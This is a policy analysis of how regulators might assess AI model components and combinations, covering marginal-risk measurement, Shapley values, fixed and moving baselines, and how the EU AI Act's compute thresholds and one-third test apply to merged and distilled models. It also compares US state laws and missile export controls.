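A regulator could instead test each new artifact with a fixed set of partners. With ten standard partners, 1,000 artifacts would need at most 10,000 tests, and each new artifact would add 10 tests instead of 1,000. This works if an artifact that does little with the standard partners also does little with the other artifacts.

Researchers disagree about whether tests of individual fine-tunes can predict how well they will merge. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability, meaning how well a fine-tune's knowledge survives merging, as a property of the fine-tune itself. It finds that fine-tunes merge better when the base model was already good at the task. On this view, merging a fine-tune with a few others should be enough to tell whether it merges well.

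Zhou and colleagues argue that mergeability also depends on the partner and the merging method. On average, the five measures that best predicted success under one method overlapped by only 64% with the best five under another, and some measures helped under one method but hurt under another. They also point out that the rival view rests on experiments with low-rank adapters and mainly one merging method. Their own evidence comes from image classifiers, so neither side has shown much about large language models. Until there is better evidence on those models, a regulator should test components with different merging methods as well as different partners.

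Test results also depend on the choice of partners. Lee and colleagues' vision encoder did much better with larger versions of Qwen3, so testing it only with the smallest would have seriously underestimated it. The standard set should therefore include the strongest public models that fit the artifact, and the regulator would have to repeat some tests whenever a stronger one came out.

Testing components with a standard set of partners is better at catching accidental combinations than deliberate splitting. A developer who trains components to work together, as Chen and colleagues did with their paired adapters, can design each one to need a particular partner. If the developer hasn't released that partner yet, it won't be in the standard set.

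## Measuring what one more released component adds

Testing a new artifact with standard partners shows what the combination can do, but people could already do some of that without the new artifact. The marginal contribution of a new artifact i, C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S), subtracts the capability people could already build from S, the set of artifacts already available.

How much a component adds depends heavily on the choice of S. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.6's vision encoder and a connector added 14.5 points to GLM-5.2's score on MMMU-Pro. But Kimi K2.6 was itself public and could already process images, so the same two parts added less, and possibly nothing, to what was available at the time.

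### Marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over whole open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

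Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed these steps. In two trial analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

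Marginal risk is broader than marginal contribution because it also depends on attackers and defences. A component could add 10 points of capability but very little risk if defenders gained more from it than attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover threats nobody has thought of.

A few months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, is greater for large general models than for other technology, and comes from future releases "over and above" the weights already public. Under this definition, S is everything developers have released so far.

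NTIA concluded that the evidence in 2024 neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model may appear only after its release.

NTIA's approach doesn't suit components well because it covers models with at least tens of billions of weights, and CLIP's image encoder and LLaVA-1.5's connector have far fewer. NTIA makes an exception for biological design tools, which it thinks deserve attention at any size if they are capable enough.

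### Comparisons by developers and in the EU Code

According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six large developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have safety frameworks that take into account how much risk a model adds to what rival companies' models already pose. In practice, a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. DeepSeek's three review levels also depend on how a new model compares with rival models.

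The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a version of this comparison. Its safety chapter tells developers to gather background information on each serious risk, and suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. It also exempts a model from the commitment to guard its weights against theft if at least one publicly downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little.

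Developers can skip some other duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks were acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

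Small increases could add up if each exempt model became the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. A model that used the exemption has skipped part of that assessment, so it probably can't serve as the next reference.

These provisions compare one model with another, but marginal contribution depends on what people could build with both. Suppose a withheld model is weaker overall than the best public model but has a much better vision encoder. If "inferior" means weaker overall, the Code would exempt the withheld model from the theft commitment, even though a thief could publish the encoder and others could attach it to the stronger model. The Code does list interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, so a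 careful developer could still examine such a combination. But the chapter covers few publishers of components. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed attempt at this concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to estimate what the model would add to the public's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They tested the ordinary model and a version they had adapted to do as well as possible in those fields. The adapted version represented what a skilled attacker could produce with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the ability to train a comparable model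 from scratch.

The biology evaluation compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with the open models shows whether gpt-oss adds anything to what people can already download. The comparison with o3 is closer to a test against a fixed threshold, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability. A model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

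| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long written answers | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better | Worse |
| Average of four outside tests | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About equal |

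Wallace and colleagues tested the ordinary gpt-oss without web browsing and found that another open model already scored at or near its level on most of their biology tests. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the same study as finding that the release could add new biological risk. Both descriptions are fair, and they can differ so much in tone because nobody has settled how large an addition must be to count as significant.

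The cybersecurity results don't measure how much gpt-oss adds to what other open models can already do, because o3 was the only comparison. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's reassurance on cybersecurity therefore depended on the models' poor performance in absolute terms. That argument was reasonable in August 2025 but becomes weaker as models improve.

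Even in biology, the measurement has errors in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't adapt the rival open models as they had adapted gpt-oss, so they underestimated what people could already do and made gpt-oss appear to add more than it did. They also didn't test gpt-oss together with other published models. They acknowledge that combining it with other language models might have improved its performance, in which case they underestimated what the release added. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some margins of error were several points wide.

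The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking too late for the outside biology tests, so the available models changed while the study was under way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. If that gap held, some open model had probably caught up with o3 by mid-2026, and releasing gpt-oss for the first time now would add little or nothing.

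Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released open models of similar capability within weeks, for not presenting comparable evaluations.

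### How the answer depends on order

Suppose a language model scores 60 alone and 75 with both a vision encoder and a connector, and no other combination of the parts gives any gain. A regulator who measures each part as it comes out will get different results depending on the order of release.

| Order of release | Language model adds | Encoder adds | Connector adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, encoder, connector | 60 | 0 | 15 |
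| Language model, connector, encoder | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Encoder, language model, connector | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| Connector, language model, encoder | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Encoder, connector, language model | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Connector, encoder, language model | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 5 | 5 |

If the language model is already public, the last small part released adds 15 points, whichever part it is, and the one before it adds nothing. The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation. They always add up to the score of the complete set, here 75, and don't depend on the order of release.

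Shapley values are useful for dividing responsibility among components, but a release decision depends on what a component adds to those already public. If the language model and encoder are already public, withholding the connector withholds 15 points of capability, even though its Shapley value is only 5. If only the language model is public, publishing the encoder adds nothing yet, but it greatly increases what the connector would add. Calculating Shapley values also requires a score for every combination of parts, which means 8 scores for three parts and more than a million for twenty.

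The encoder's contribution is zero partly because the calculation assumes the builder does no training. C(S) allows a fixed training budget. If that budget covers a connector, the language model and encoder together are already worth 75, because the builder can train the connector. Publishing the encoder then adds the full 15 points, and publishing a finished connector adds nothing. A regulator who tested only ready-made combinations would approve the encoder and object to the connector, when it was too late to make much difference.

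### Many small additions

A limit on marginal contribution can also fail even when every part works immediately and every measurement is correct. Suppose the best system people can build from public artifacts scores 60, the threshold T is 70, and a rule permits any release that adds less than 4 points.

| Release | Best system before | Best system after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
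|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 63 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 66 | 69 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 69 | 72 | 3 | 12 |
| E, a copy of D | 72 | 72 | 0 | 12 |

All five releases pass, but the public ends up with a system above the threshold. If Pₖ is the pool of public artifacts after k releases, the separate contributions add up to the whole increase:

[C(P₁) − C(P₀)] + … + [C(Pₙ) − C(Pₙ₋₁)] = C(Pₙ) − C(P₀)

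A limit on the bracket for each release doesn't limit the total unless the number of releases is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method and recommend also considering absolute risk, since a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

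Lowering the limit on how much capability a release may add doesn't help much, because tests can't reliably detect small gains. If a test's margin of error is 3 points, a regulator can't tell a release that adds 2 points from one that adds nothing. Ten such releases would add 20 points, which the same test would easily detect if the regulator compared the final pool of components with the original one.

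### Parts that others already supply

One objection is that withholding a component achieves little if people can get the same thing elsewhere. In the table, blocking release E would change nothing because D is already public. The objection is quite strong for published weights, since nobody can recall them and a second copy rarely gives a builder anything new.

The reply is weaker when the alternative is a closed model, because a company can monitor or block that model's users. Publishing an equally capable model with open weights still lets people use the capability without those controls. Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with both a restricted release and the status quo, but they want the analyst to check how well the restrictions work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

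The reply can also justify a release that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose two laboratories have equivalent encoders, and the language model and connector needed to use them are already public. The first encoder released adds 15 points and the second adds nothing. If each laboratory assumes the other will publish, each can say its own encoder adds nothing, and both encoders are released. NTIA's comparison avoids this mistake if regulators apply it strictly, because it subtracts only what people have already released, not what they might release later.

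Shapley values give no better guidance here. When the set contains two equivalent encoders, each has a value of 1.25 points, compared with 5 for a single encoder. Each publisher could therefore claim to have contributed very little, even though withholding both encoders would have kept 15 points of capability from the public.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering other people's lives, and that normalizing this reasoning discourages developers from coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks. NTIA partly agrees, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. But this argument is mainly about what developers should do before the first release. Once the first encoder is public, blocking the second might help maintain a norm, but it won't remove the capability.

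### Fixed and moving baselines

Much of this disagreement comes from developers choosing S differently. With a moving baseline, S includes everything available on the day of the decision, as in the table's column for what each release adds. With a fixed baseline, S includes only what was available on some earlier date, as in the column for what has been added since the start.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the choice of baseline in developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently state which they use. It recommends that they make this clear, because with a post-AI baseline each new model can look safe while the combined risk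 becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline detects the accumulation in the table. If the rule allows a total increase of up to 10 points, A, B and C pass and D fails. But if someone publishes D anyway, perhaps in another country, the total rises to 12 and the rule blocks every later release, including E and adapters that add nothing. A fixed baseline is good at showing that the public pool has become dangerous, but poor at identifying which releases are still worth blocking. A moving baseline has the opposite strengths, so a regulator who relies on only one will miss important information.

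The AI Act also defines systemic risk by a moving standard, as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, an older model can fall outside the definition without becoming less capable, and so can an equally capable new model built from public parts. (The Act's separate threshold for training compute is fixed.) If the standard rises as fast as the capabilities available from public components, a combination of those components could become as dangerous as the models that first prompted the rules and still not count as advanced.

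## How AI rules in force count combined models

The AI Act's compute thresholds are fixed numbers, so in principle anyone can calculate whether a combined model exceeds them. The method is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission published the text in July 2025 and planned to adopt it formally after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). It now offers the guidelines in all 24 official EU languages. They aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. (Several cross-references in the July text are off by three. The one-third test is in paragraph 63, for example, but other passages place it in paragraph 60.)

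The thresholds determine the duties of a model's provider, and none of them bans a release. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

| Test | Duties it triggers |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or turns text into images or video | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
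| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights |
| A modification that takes more than a third of the original model's training compute | The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model |

A provider who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

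Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also ask a provider to recall a model, though a recall would have little effect on weights people have already downloaded.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

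The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided it couldn't list those tasks precisely, so it uses compute and type of output as indicators. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission singles out language because models that generate it can "use language to communicate, store knowledge, and reason".

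The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is still outside the rules if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose music, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model trained to play chess or predict the weather also fails the output test. A model below 10²³ FLOP can, in exceptional cases, still be general-purpose if it has a wide range of abilities.

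These exceptions resemble Aguirre's distinction between narrow and general systems. They make sense for a model that people use alone, but the Commission doesn't consider what a narrow model could do when combined with something else. The definition mentions that a general-purpose model can be integrated into many downstream systems, which is true of a good encoder, but it also requires the model itself to be general. At this stage, the EU therefore assesses each model separately.

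### What goes into the total

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that directly updated the model's weights. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider has to estimate cumulative compute, which generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Included in cumulative compute | Not included |
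|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or builds in | Training the teachers used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
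| | Research that only taught people how to train better |

For merging, the text says that "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". The EU's count is therefore partly a rule about combinations, because it includes the compute used to train every parent of a merged model. However, the passage is about cumulative compute. If someone merges two small models trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP each, it is unclear whether the total of 1.2 × 10²³ counts towards the lower threshold, since merging itself doesn't train anything. This uncertainty matters less at the lower threshold because the Commission can still look at what the merged model does.

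Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

A model that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards to meet it, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage systemic risk rather than evidence that none exists.

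### An encoder and a distilled student

An image encoder such as CLIP's produces lists of numbers, not text or pictures, so it fails the output test regardless of its training compute. None of the duties in the table apply to its publisher unless the encoder could be considered exceptionally general.

An encoder that carries no duties of its own could still push a language model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts the compute behind existing weights that a developer integrates into a model, and a frozen encoder seems to fit that description. If a language model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and an encoder took 4 × 10²³, neither would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would total 1.01 × 10²⁵. However, an excess this small is well within the permitted error.

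Distillation is treated much more leniently, because the teacher's training doesn't count. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion weights took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it writes 10 billion tokens of private training text for a student. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

The student's provider has to count the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used to generate the text, but not the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher. If somebody had already published the text, the provider wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate it either, because public synthetic data can be indistinguishable from other public data. Aguirre's proposal would add the teacher's compute to the student's, putting the same student above 10²⁵ FLOP.

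The difference between merging and distillation can decide a model's legal status. Imagine a base model trained with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ten specialists made from it with 2 × 10²³ each:

- Merging all ten: 8.5 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 2 × 10²³ = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Distilling them into a copy of the base, with 10²³ FLOP for the student's training: 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The merged model exceeds the threshold but the student doesn't, even if both learn the same skills from the same specialists. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, on-policy distillation preserved more of the specialists' gains than merging did, so the model with the lower compute count was the better one. The Commission seems to have anticipated that a developer might distil its own models, because it excludes the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

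There are practical reasons for leaving the teacher model's compute out of the EU's count. A builder who trains on text from a closed model often can't know how much compute went into that model, and much of the internet now contains text written by AI. But the exclusion makes the EU's count least informative about this way of combining models, which leaves the fewest traces in the weights.

### The one-third test

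Most people who combine models start with somebody else's weights, and the AI Act doesn't specify when they become providers. The Commission considers them providers only if they cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A relative limit is meant to treat large and small models equally, because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications exceed the limit at present, and its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

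Joining published parts takes far less compute than the limit. Even the final stage of Branch-Train-MiX took only 7% of the original Llama's compute. Attaching LLaVA-1.5's encoder took a far smaller share, yet it let a text model answer questions about pictures.

That seems to be a "significant change" in capability, though the term leaves room for judgement. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a modification that took little training as significant if its effects were large, but builders can't be sure that it will. The Commission reasons that most modifications involve training on more data, and that more training means more change. Reassembly can produce a large change with little new training, because somebody else has already done most of it.

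If a builder doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) when the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) when it doesn't. Oddly, whether a fine-tuner becomes a provider can then depend on whether another company disclosed its compute. Fine-tuning a model of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with another 10²³ uses only 1.25% of the original compute, far below a third. But if the base model's developer never disclosed its compute and nobody can estimate it, the same fine-tune uses about three times the 3.3 × 10²² limit, and the fine-tuner becomes a provider.

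### Merging two independent models

Suppose two companies each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither model exceeds 10²⁵, so neither company has to notify the Commission or assess systemic risks. A third party then downloads both and merges them. The cumulative total is

6 × 10²⁴ + 6 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the threshold. To become the provider under the one-third test, however, the third party must have used more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the modification. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations, about ten trillion times too few.

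The one-third test could also be read as counting the second model's compute toward the modification. The Commission tells modifiers to use the annex's definition of training compute, and the annex includes the compute behind merged weights when it describes the cumulative count. On this reading, the modification used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 100% of the original model's compute, and the builder is clearly the provider. That result is sensible, since adding a whole second model is hardly a minor change. But the annex's sentence on merging concerns the total for the finished model, while the one-third test concerns the modification. The text doesn't say that builders should also count the compute behind merged weights toward the modification.

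The builder also may not count as modifying a model. The one-third test assumes a single original, but this merge has two equal parent models. A court might decide that the builder developed a new model and put it on the market, which would make the builder a provider regardless of the test. The Commission's section on modifiers and systemic risk doesn't settle the question, because it covers only changes to a model already classified as posing systemic risk.

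The question of significant change remains under all of these readings, and the technical evidence on it favours the builder. Averaging independently trained networks usually ruins them, so the merged file could have a cumulative count of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still produce nonsense. A provider could then easily rebut the presumption, but would still have to notify the Commission first. A better method, such as Cui and colleagues' matching of units, might avoid the damage without adding much compute. The builder's status would then depend on how much the model had improved.

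If one company trained both models and merged them itself, it is the provider and has to count all 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it instead published the two models separately and left the merging to its users, neither release would cross the threshold.

### Merging two fine-tunes of one base

Now take a base model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and two fine-tunes that each add 10²³. Each fine-tune has a total of 8.1 × 10²⁴. There are two ways to count a merge of them:

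- Base counted twice: 2 × (8 × 10²⁴ + 10²³) = 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Base counted once: 8 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²³ = 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first total is above the threshold and the second is below it. The guidelines require the builder to include the compute used to train the combined weights, but they don't cover cases where two sets of weights share a training history, so they don't settle which total is right.

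Counting the base once is much more plausible, because its developer performed those 8 × 10²⁴ operations only once and the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Counting it twice would also be absurd, since merging a model with an exact copy of itself would double its official compute without changing the model. A merge of twelve fine-tunes would count the base twelve times. Still, a cautious provider who looked up the reported totals for both parents might add them and notify the Commission unnecessarily.

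| | Two independent models | Two fine-tunes, base counted twice | Two fine-tunes, base counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.62 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Range within the 30% margin | 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵ | 1.13 to 2.11 × 10²⁵ | 0.57 to 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Above 10²⁵? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit under the one-third test | 2 × 10²⁴ | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

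Even with the base counted once, enough fine-tunes would eventually cross the line. The 21st fine-tune brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the added training doesn't exceed a third of the base's until the 27th. With between 21 and 26 fine-tunes, the merged model would be above the threshold for systemic risk while its builder stayed below the one-third limit, even on the reading that charges the builder for all the fine-tuning. (Merging that many fine-tunes of one base would probably improve it very little, so this is more a flaw in the arithmetic than a likely danger.)

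### Who is responsible for the combination

The Commission justifies the one-third test by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to keep assessing that risk while the model is in use. The developer of such a language model should therefore at least have considered that someone might attach a new encoder to it.

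This arrangement fails when every part was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. None of the original providers has to assess systemic risk, and whoever combines the parts may not count as a provider. The combined model might then exceed the threshold with no one required to notify the Commission. A release rule that assesses each artifact separately leaves the same gap.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. That would let it respond to a combination that proved unexpectedly capable, but only after someone had noticed it, and the Commission would also need to identify a provider to carry out the duties. Citing an internal document, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission has given low priority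 this year to rules on the criteria for designation.

Responsibility is easier to assign when the combination is planned. If a consortium has different organisations develop a model and then puts it on the market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. A project like FlexOlmo would therefore have an obvious party responsible for the joined network. The Commission also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists merging and distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next. So a company can't escape its continuing duties just by calling a merged version a new model, but the lifecycle rule doesn't cover an unrelated person who downloads and combines the parts.

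Licences are of limited use for preventing combinations, because a provider loses the open-source exemption if it forbids people to modify a model or to distribute the model or its components. The licence may include proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a general ban on merging would probably go too far. The guidelines don't address technical obstacles such as MergeLock, which make merging useless but leave users with a legal right to modify the weights.

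The Commission takes a broader view of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, which a different part of the Act covers. Its 2026 draft guidelines treat several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission would assess split architectures as a whole to prevent circumvention. The drafts concern systems with an intended purpose, which a published encoder may not have, but they show that the Commission is willing to assess a product as a whole even if its developer has divided it up.

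### Enforcement and possible changes

Many components in public repositories are older than the rules. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include many of the language models used in the experiments on merging and adapters. For newer models, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

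The compute thresholds appear unchanged after the first round of amendments. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published in July, describes 10²³ FLOP as the current indicator for general-purpose models. Its summary of the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, lists no change to the compute thresholds. Euronews (2025) reported that when the Commission proposed that law, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk.

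Raising the threshold would exclude some merged models, including both examples above if the new threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wouldn't clarify how to count a shared base or when merging makes someone a provider.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also had a category for derivatives, which included lightly fine-tuned copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software. A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million would have become a covered model itself. The bill would therefore have applied to combinations that included a covered model, but not to a powerful combination of models that were each below the threshold.

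The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's rules would not have taken the original frontier model into account. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's newer law, so the June wording is a useful example of a distillation clause but not a reliable guide to what developers must now do.

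California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law has no separate category for derivatives and no rule for merging or distillation.

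Its definition of a frontier developer is even harder to apply to combined models than the EU's one-third test. The developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose someone merges two independent models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Their combined training comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither original developer used more than 10²⁶, and the person who merged them used very little computing power. On the most natural reading, the merged model has no frontier developer, however capable it is. In the EU, a regulator could at least argue that the merge caused a significant change.

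## Export controls on parts, subsystems and kits

Governments restricted missiles, computer chips and guns long before anyone regulated AI models, and they have had to handle buyers who order parts instead of the finished product. Some rules list important parts by name or continue to control a part after it is built into another product. Others count separate orders together or treat a kit as the finished product. Officials designed nearly all of these rules for physical goods, and some apply to model weights better than others.

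### Missiles and their major subsystems

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an agreement among governments to limit exports of missile technology, which it divides into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, the facilities that produce them, and major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines, guidance systems and re-entry vehicles. Category II covers other complete systems with a range of at least 300 km, and a long list of equipment and materials, most of which also have non-missile uses.

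The MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting any Category I item, whatever its purpose. Governments consider Category II exports case by case and have more freedom to approve them. Each government applies the guidelines through its own laws, so practice can shift without changes to the lists. In September 2025, for example, the US State Department said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft, a change that makes approval easier.

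A buyer who has a rocket engine has solved one of the hardest problems in building a missile, even though the engine can't hit a target by itself. Category I therefore controls parts based on what they could be combined to build. Experts decided in advance which parts matter most and listed them, so an official only has to check whether an item is on the list.

A similar list for AI would presumably start with broadly trained language models, since they supplied most of the breadth in the experiments on merging and on adding vision. But a rule that assesses each artifact separately would usually restrict such a model already. Listing parts would help more with narrow fine-tunes of a withheld general model, which might pass that rule. The list would also need frequent revision. Missiles have needed engines and guidance for decades, whereas builders of vision-language models went from BLIP-2's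 elaborate connector to LLaVA's single matrix in a few months.

Under the guidelines, a system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I if someone could separate, remove or duplicate that item. An exporter therefore can't avoid the controls by shipping a removable Category I engine inside an otherwise unrestricted vehicle.

Applied to AI, this rule would cover models that keep their parts separate. If the vision encoder that Lee and colleagues took from Kimi K2.6 were on the list, the rule would restrict Kimi K2.6 as a whole. The rule would work less well for merging, because a builder usually can't recover the original models from an average of their weights. It would not cover distillation, which doesn't copy any weights.

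### Controlled parts inside other products

Lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are often more lenient. Under a note in the EU's list, an uncontrolled product needs a licence if a controlled component is its "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove or repurpose that component. Officials weigh the component's quantity, its value and the know-how in it.

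An image encoder would rarely be the principal element of a vision-language model, because the language model is usually far larger. An official who judged by quantity would let a controlled encoder through inside the larger model, even though anyone could extract it from the file in minutes. The MTCR's rule avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how important the part is to the whole.

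The United States also has a *de minimis* rule for foreign products that contain American parts. For most destinations, US export rules don't apply to such a product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries, and some sensitive content brings a product under the rules however small its share. A $1,000 machine with $200 of controlled American parts would be exempt under the 25% limit but not the 10% limit.

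This calculation is hard to apply to free files because they have no price. A regulator could count weights instead, but a part's share of the weights is a poor guide to what it contributes. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the encoder and connector hold only about 4% of the weights, but the model can't process images without them.

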